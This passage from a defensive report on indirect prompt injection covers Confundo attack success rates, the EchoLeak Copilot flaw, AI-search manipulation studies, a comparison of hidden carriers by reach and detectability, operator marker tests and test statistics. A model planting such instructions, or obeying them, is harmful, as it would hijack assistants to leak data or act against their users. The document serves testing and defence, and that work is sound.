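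The most useful result for judging whether not knowing the pipeline stops an attacker comes from a version of Confundo trained without pipeline differences. Its success fell from 88% to 59% with Llama-3-8B and to 62% with another model. Training for these differences therefore explains most of the gap between Confundo and AuthChain. Ordinary preprocessing made the older methods much less effective, and this training recovered the lost effectiveness.

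The results may not carry over fully to commands. Confundo's training rewards passages that still work after a splitter cuts them in half, which is easier to achieve with a false claim than with a command. The main test also used much smaller chunks than current defaults and a search method that Confundo was trained on. The attacker also knew the question, which is its biggest advantage over a truly blind attacker.

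### Evidence from commercial products

Attacks have worked on commercial products whose pipelines are secret, but nearly all of the researchers could watch the results and adjust.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that a single email from outside could lead Copilot to leak confidential data when an employee later asked it a question. The employee did not have to click on anything. The attack got past a classifier built to detect planted instructions and bypassed restrictions on links and images in Copilot's answers. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

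Secrecy offers little protection for a pipeline that anyone can rent. The EchoLeak attacker can email the target company but cannot question its Copilot. The researchers still built a working demonstration, presumably by testing it on a Copilot of their own. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted the product by mid-2024, and an attacker who can study one customer's copy learns a good deal about all the others.

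Studies of AI search, where the attacker also had feedback, reach similar results. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) put pages about invented products online and asked Bing Copilot to recommend a camera. With planted instructions, it recommended their fake camera over real brands 59.4% of the time, up from 34.0%. The researchers could question Bing as often as they liked, and they told it to search their own site, which largely removed the problem of getting retrieved. When several competing pages contained such instructions, all of them lost recommendations overall. A blind attacker cannot know whether a competitor's page will appear beside theirs.

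*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this research, considers the weakness established but notes that the products have since changed. It also says that tests often skip the search step. In one test on Perplexity, for example, a planted instruction moved its target up about three places, but the researchers had supplied the web addresses themselves.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (October 2026) did include the search. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, they published 27 ordinary, visible articles on nine public platforms, such as Medium and YouTube, and then questioned ten AI search products for a week. The articles contained no planted instructions. They covered an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion, with distinctive phrases or figures that the researchers could look for in the answers. Eight of the ten products cited an article about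 the invented concept within seven days. Of the 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated one of the distinctive details.

Products repeated planted details much less often when the planted articles competed with other pages. After a product first cited an article on the invented concept, 32.2% of its later answers on that topic repeated a planted detail. For the opinion, which many other pages discussed, the figure was 3.5%. Two of the products, Perplexity and Yuanbao, cited the articles on the concept but never repeated a planted detail from them. An AI search product can therefore cite a page without the page's wording visibly affecting the answer.

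Liu's group had an important advantage because they had recorded, a month earlier, which websites each product tends to cite, and they published on those. In a separate test, they put 40 posts on a site they ran themselves, and none was cited within a week. An author who couldn't see the products' answers might have kept posting there instead of trying another site. But an attacker can hire someone who knows where to publish. The researchers paid a marketing service $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The service published 13 posts on five platforms, and an AI search product cited one of them within an hour.

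### Careless and prepared authors

Most known planted instructions on the public web come from people who seem to have made little effort to fit them to any pipeline. Many seem to have copied a stock phrase. More than half of the instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' collection (8,469) ask for useless output such as random numbers, and only 13 ask for secrets or a system prompt. Someone who wants to annoy scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) can add a header in a minute and loses nothing if most scrapers never read it, so a success rate near zero may be good enough.

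A prepared attacker chooses a carrier and wording that should survive in many systems, perhaps after testing them on public software. Chen and colleagues show how much preparation can matter in AI search. In their second experiment, they built 450 websites in nine groups of 50. One group was unmodified, one used an old trick for fooling search engines, and the other seven each used a different technique meant for AI search. When the team restricted Perplexity's search to these sites, 28% of the sites it retrieved used the most successful technique and 7% were unmodified. No technique worked best on every product, and on Storm the same technique did slightly worse than no modification. The sites competed only with one another, so these shares do not show how they would have ranked on the open web.

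Instructions that researchers collect from the web and replay against current models rarely work, but most were written by careless authors, so this result gives little indication of what a prepared author could achieve. Confundo's 88% applies to a specialist with a trained model and a known question, and few people who add instructions to web pages have both. An operator who counts attempts will mostly see careless ones, even if prepared attackers cause most of the harm.

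### Why no placement is best

An attacker who cannot see the pipeline weighs a carrier's reach (how many different pipelines would pass it on) against its exposure (the chance that a person or a filter will notice the instruction). The table compares common carriers on both.

| Carrier | Pipelines that pass it on | People who might notice it | Filters that might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible body text | nearly all | any reader | those that judge wording |
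| White or tiny body text | most that extract text, few that read an image of the page | someone who selects the text or wonders about a gap | those that check contrast and size, or compare the text with an image |
| Text with display:none | those that read the source | someone who inspects the code | nearly any visibility filter |
| Comments and metadata | those that keep the source or ask for these fields | someone who inspects the code | ordinary text extraction often drops them |
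| HTTP headers | those that keep the raw response | someone who inspects the response | most fetching software drops them |
| Writing inside an image | those that use OCR or a vision model | anyone who looks at the image | those that read images |

No carrier is best at both reaching different pipelines and staying hidden, because some pipelines work from a page's text and others from its appearance. To reach both a system that extracts the text and one that reads a screenshot, an instruction has to be in the text and legible on the screen, where people can read it too. If the attacker hides it, the system that reads the screenshot never receives it. Hiding it also creates a mismatch between text and appearance, which visibility filters are designed to detect. Thienpreecha and Subramanian describe this mismatch as underlying several kinds of attack.

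Hidden carriers that can survive conversion still differ in how often they work. In Guo and Wei's undefended system, instructions in hidden spans worked more than three times as often as those in labels for screen readers. An attacker can reach more systems by putting copies of the instruction in several carriers, but each copy gives a filter another chance to flag the page.

*Confundo* describes a test homepage for an invented person, with hidden text added to confuse any RAG system that copied the page without permission. Of 40 questions that a system could answer from the unprotected page, it could answer only two from the protected one. The text was hidden with a style such as display:none, so a system that read the page as a browser displays it would probably have been unaffected. A site owner may accept missing such systems, because visible nonsense would drive away human visitors.

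The risk that someone will notice visible instructions also depends on who reads the document. Opposing lawyers read a motion closely, but few people study every email, review or product page that an assistant processes for them. The EchoLeak email needed no hidden text. It read like a normal business request, and Copilot could use it even if the employee never opened it. Visible text gets through the widest range of pipelines, and when nobody reads it, only the model itself and filters that judge its wording can stop it.

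## How can an operator test what a pipeline lets through?

An operator can test what a pipeline drops, while a blind attacker has to guess. The operator puts a harmless marker in each part of a file that can hold text, sends the file through the system and checks which markers come out. The test is safe to run on a live system because the markers contain no commands.

### A marker in every carrier

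A marker is a word that appears nowhere else in the collection, such as "velbrin" or "tosquel". The fruit names on the library page also served as markers, but "apple" could appear in an ordinary document. Invented words in plain letters also pass through Unicode normalization unchanged.

The operator puts a different marker in each carrier, as in Li's tests of Office converters. On a web page, the carriers would include the visible text and each place where the library page held a fruit. The file should then enter the system the same way outside content does. *AI security testing*, a guide from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, recommends loading a test document through the real pipeline and confirming that the search returns it before testing whether the model acts on it.

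The operator looks for the markers in the output of every step: the fetched file, the converted text, the filtered text, the stored chunks, the chunks that the search and the reranker select, and the finished prompt. If a marker disappears between two outputs, the step between them dropped it. The finished prompt alone would not show whether a filter removed the marker or the search picked other chunks.

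Some steps need specially placed markers. To test chunking, the operator can put markers at the start and end of a long passage, then check whether both land in the same chunk. Numbered markers at regular intervals show roughly where a length limit falls. For retrieval, the marker should be in a sentence about something users ask about, because a search is unlikely to select an invented word on its own. If a fetch tool summarizes pages, the marker can be part of a fact, such as a reference code, so the operator can compare the results of a question that needs the code with those of one that doesn't.

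Good logs make this easier. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends recording the preprocessing steps and, for each request, the IDs and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the chunks that reach the model after reranking. It advises against logging the chunks' text, because that could leak private data. The hashes also help investigators trace a real planted instruction back to its document. But they don't show whether a later length limit cut a chunk short, so it makes sense to save the whole prompt when testing with a harmless file.

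Markers such as "velbrin" cannot test filters that check wording, because nothing in them would trigger removal. PhantomLint, for example, would skip "velbrin" because it resembles none of the tool's stock phrases. To test these filters, an operator needs real instructions with harmless effects.

### An invented example

Suppose a housing association uses a RAG system to answer staff questions about contractors' Word documents. The operator's test file is a two-page notice about boiler repairs with five markers. The operator runs the test in January and again in June, after replacing the converter. Staff had complained that the assistant missed emergency phone numbers in page footers, which the new converter reads.

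| Carrier | January: converted text | January: prompt | June: converted text | June: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible paragraph | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Footer | dropped | dropped | kept | kept |
| Reviewer's comment | dropped | dropped | kept | kept |
| Image description | dropped | dropped | kept | dropped |
| Hidden body text | kept | kept | dropped | dropped |

The new converter fixed the footers and stopped passing on hidden text. But it began passing on comments, which nobody had asked for, so an instruction that a contractor had planted in a comment a year earlier would now get through.

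The image description got through conversion, but the search did not select the chunk that contained it. This is weak protection because another question might retrieve the same chunk.

A RAG system keeps the chunks it made with the old converter until it processes the documents again, so an upgrade may leave stored documents unaffected for months and then affect them all at once. Loading the test file right after the upgrade gives the operator a chance to find the problem before then.

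### Protection that can disappear unnoticed

The old converter had protected the housing association by accident, because it left out comments. Its developers had not promised this, and nobody at the association knew about it. When the protection ended, the software reported no error, and the assistant's answers got better because they now included the phone numbers. A deliberate filter can also fail, but it often keeps a count of what it blocks, and someone may notice when the count drops to zero.

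The way a pipeline processes documents can change even when the operator upgrades nothing. Installing another package can change which parser Beautiful Soup uses, and a long PDF can trigger a fallback route, as it apparently did in Gemini's web chat. A company that uses an online conversion service may not learn that the provider has changed it.

The operator should repeat the marker test after every change to the system, and also on a schedule to catch changes made by others. Software can compare each result with the last and report any difference. The test file should come in several versions, including one long enough to trigger any separate route the pipeline uses for long documents.

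### A page about bin collections

On September 15, 2026, Saxton ran a small test with real instructions. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections with six planted instructions, placed in: a comment, text with display:none, white text on white, alt text, a one-pixel element, and a visible note to AI assistants. Each asked for a different action, such as writing a file, running a command or emailing configuration files to an outside address, so any effect would have shown which instruction had worked.

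Text extraction dropped the comment and the alt text but let the other four instructions through. Saxton then asked about the bins in three ways: from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the correct prices and collection days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. Saxton checked the system afterwards and found no new files, tasks, sent emails or agents.

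The answers listed the four instructions, which shows that those instructions reached the models and that the models did not follow them. If the answers had covered only the bins, Saxton would have had to inspect the extracted text to rule out that all six instructions had been lost before reaching the models.

Still, a test of one page on one home system can establish very little. Another converter might have kept the alt text. The four instructions also arrived together, and the visible note may have made the models less likely to follow the others, so the test is closer to three independent trials than to twelve.

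Saxton doesn't rely on the refusals either, calling a refusal "a behaviour, not a control". A separate program blocks any session that has read a web page from writing, sending or running anything afterwards. The bin page didn't test this safeguard, because the models never attempted anything it would block. Saxton tests it by replaying tool calls, including some it should allow because their sessions have not read a web page. OWASP also recommends testing such controls without involving the model.

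### What zero failures can mean

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a system obeys a planted instruction with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for interpreting reports of operations without complications. They state the approximation for more than 30 cases, so the table uses the exact formula.

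| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that obeys no planted instructions in 60 trials could still have a rate of about 5%, which means obeying about 50 of every 1,000 it receives. Saxton's result is compatible with a rate as high as 63% if it counts as three trials.

Running one PDF through a converter 60 times amounts to a single independent trial, because the converter normally extracts the same text each time. Testing conversion requires different files, made with different programs and hiding instructions in different ways.

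A model's answers vary, so it helps to repeat tests of whether it obeys planted instructions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 report from a US government center for AI testing, describes attacks with five different goals, each tried 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% over repeated attempts.

The upper bound also applies only to the kinds of cases in the test. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The researchers could adapt their attacks to the model, so 81% is not an estimate of a blind attacker's success rate. But the new attacks were developed in one simulated setting and also worked in three others, so an attacker may not need to practice on the exact target.

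### Common mistakes

Pasting an instruction straight into the prompt tests only whether the model obeys it, so the test overstates the risk if the pipeline would have dropped the instruction. It can also understate the risk, for example if the real system would put a summary containing the instruction in the user message.

Skipping chunking or reranking causes similar errors. Without chunking, the model receives whole documents, including long instructions that a splitter might have cut. A tester who plants an instruction only in the document most likely to rank first will not learn what happens to instructions in other documents. OWASP recommends testing less relevant documents too, because a reranker can rank unexpected chunks highly. Using defenses that the tester can switch on and off, as in Guo and Wei's setup, helps identify which step made the difference.

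An operator whose system accepts web pages, PDFs and spreadsheets needs a marker file for each, and should send each file through every route that accepts it. Different routes can read the same format in different ways, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian note that systems that read PDFs only through OCR need a separate evaluation.

Testers can also mistake a technical failure for resistance. In earlier tests of Claude Code, Saxton found that most failures happened before Claude saw a page. The software refused to open the BBC's site, CNN's server rejected the request, Booking.com's page came back blank, and a small PDF arrived as compressed data. If a tester had planted instructions on pages like these, Claude would have failed to follow them only because it never received them.

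Testers should count instructions that never reached the model separately and calculate the obedience rate only from those that did. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* used server logs to check whether each assistant had fetched its test page. One assistant obeyed the hidden instruction. ChatGPT never fetched the page, so the site recorded its result as not applicable rather than as resistance. The logs could not show whether a converter had dropped the hidden text after an assistant fetched the page. Operators can check this in their own converter's output.

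### Checking that useful text gets through

The operator also needs to check that the system keeps what its users need, because a pipeline that delivered nothing would pass every test of planted instructions. OWASP calls this positive testing. It includes checking how often the defenses raise false alarms on harmless content.

The same marker file can serve both purposes if the operator decides in advance which markers should get through. The housing association would want to keep the marker in the footer and drop the one in the comment. The January test would have failed because the footer was missing, and the June test because the comment got through. Other markers could go in table cells, answers inside collapsible sections, and the last page of a long document.

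Text can survive a pipeline but lose its meaning. One converter Saxton tried split a results table so that names and scores were no longer on the same row. A search for individual markers could miss this, so the operator should put one marker in a row's label and another in its value, and check that they stay together. The operator can also ask questions with known answers. In Saxton's September test, correct answers about bin prices showed that the ordinary text had arrived intact.

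A carrier kept for its useful text also stays open to attackers, as with the visible footers that Prism passes on.

### Published guidance

OWASP's testing guide advises testers to list every source of ingested documents and every step from chunking to reranking, and to add test documents through the access an attacker would realistically have, such as a wiki edit or a comment on a support ticket. It also recommends trying malformed and oversized files on every route. Another test checks whether deleting a document also removes it from the search index and any cache. If it doesn't, a planted instruction could remain in use after someone has found it and deleted the file.

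The guide recommends testing with the same models, prompts and settings as the live system, and reporting success rates instead of a single pass or fail. It also recommends reporting what the tests did not cover, and treating an untested ingestion path as a finding rather than assuming it is safe.

Government guidance is less specific about ingestion. On November 9, 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which classifies attacks on AI systems, particularly agents, and describes ways to reduce the harm. The draft is open for comment until December 18 and is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary.

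The tests by CAISI and the UK institute are more practical, and CAISI has published its improved version of the AgentDojo benchmark, which includes fixes for bugs in the original scenarios. But AgentDojo's simulated tools give the agent the planted text directly, so the benchmark can help an operator test whether the agent obeys that text, though not whether a comment in a Word file reaches the model.
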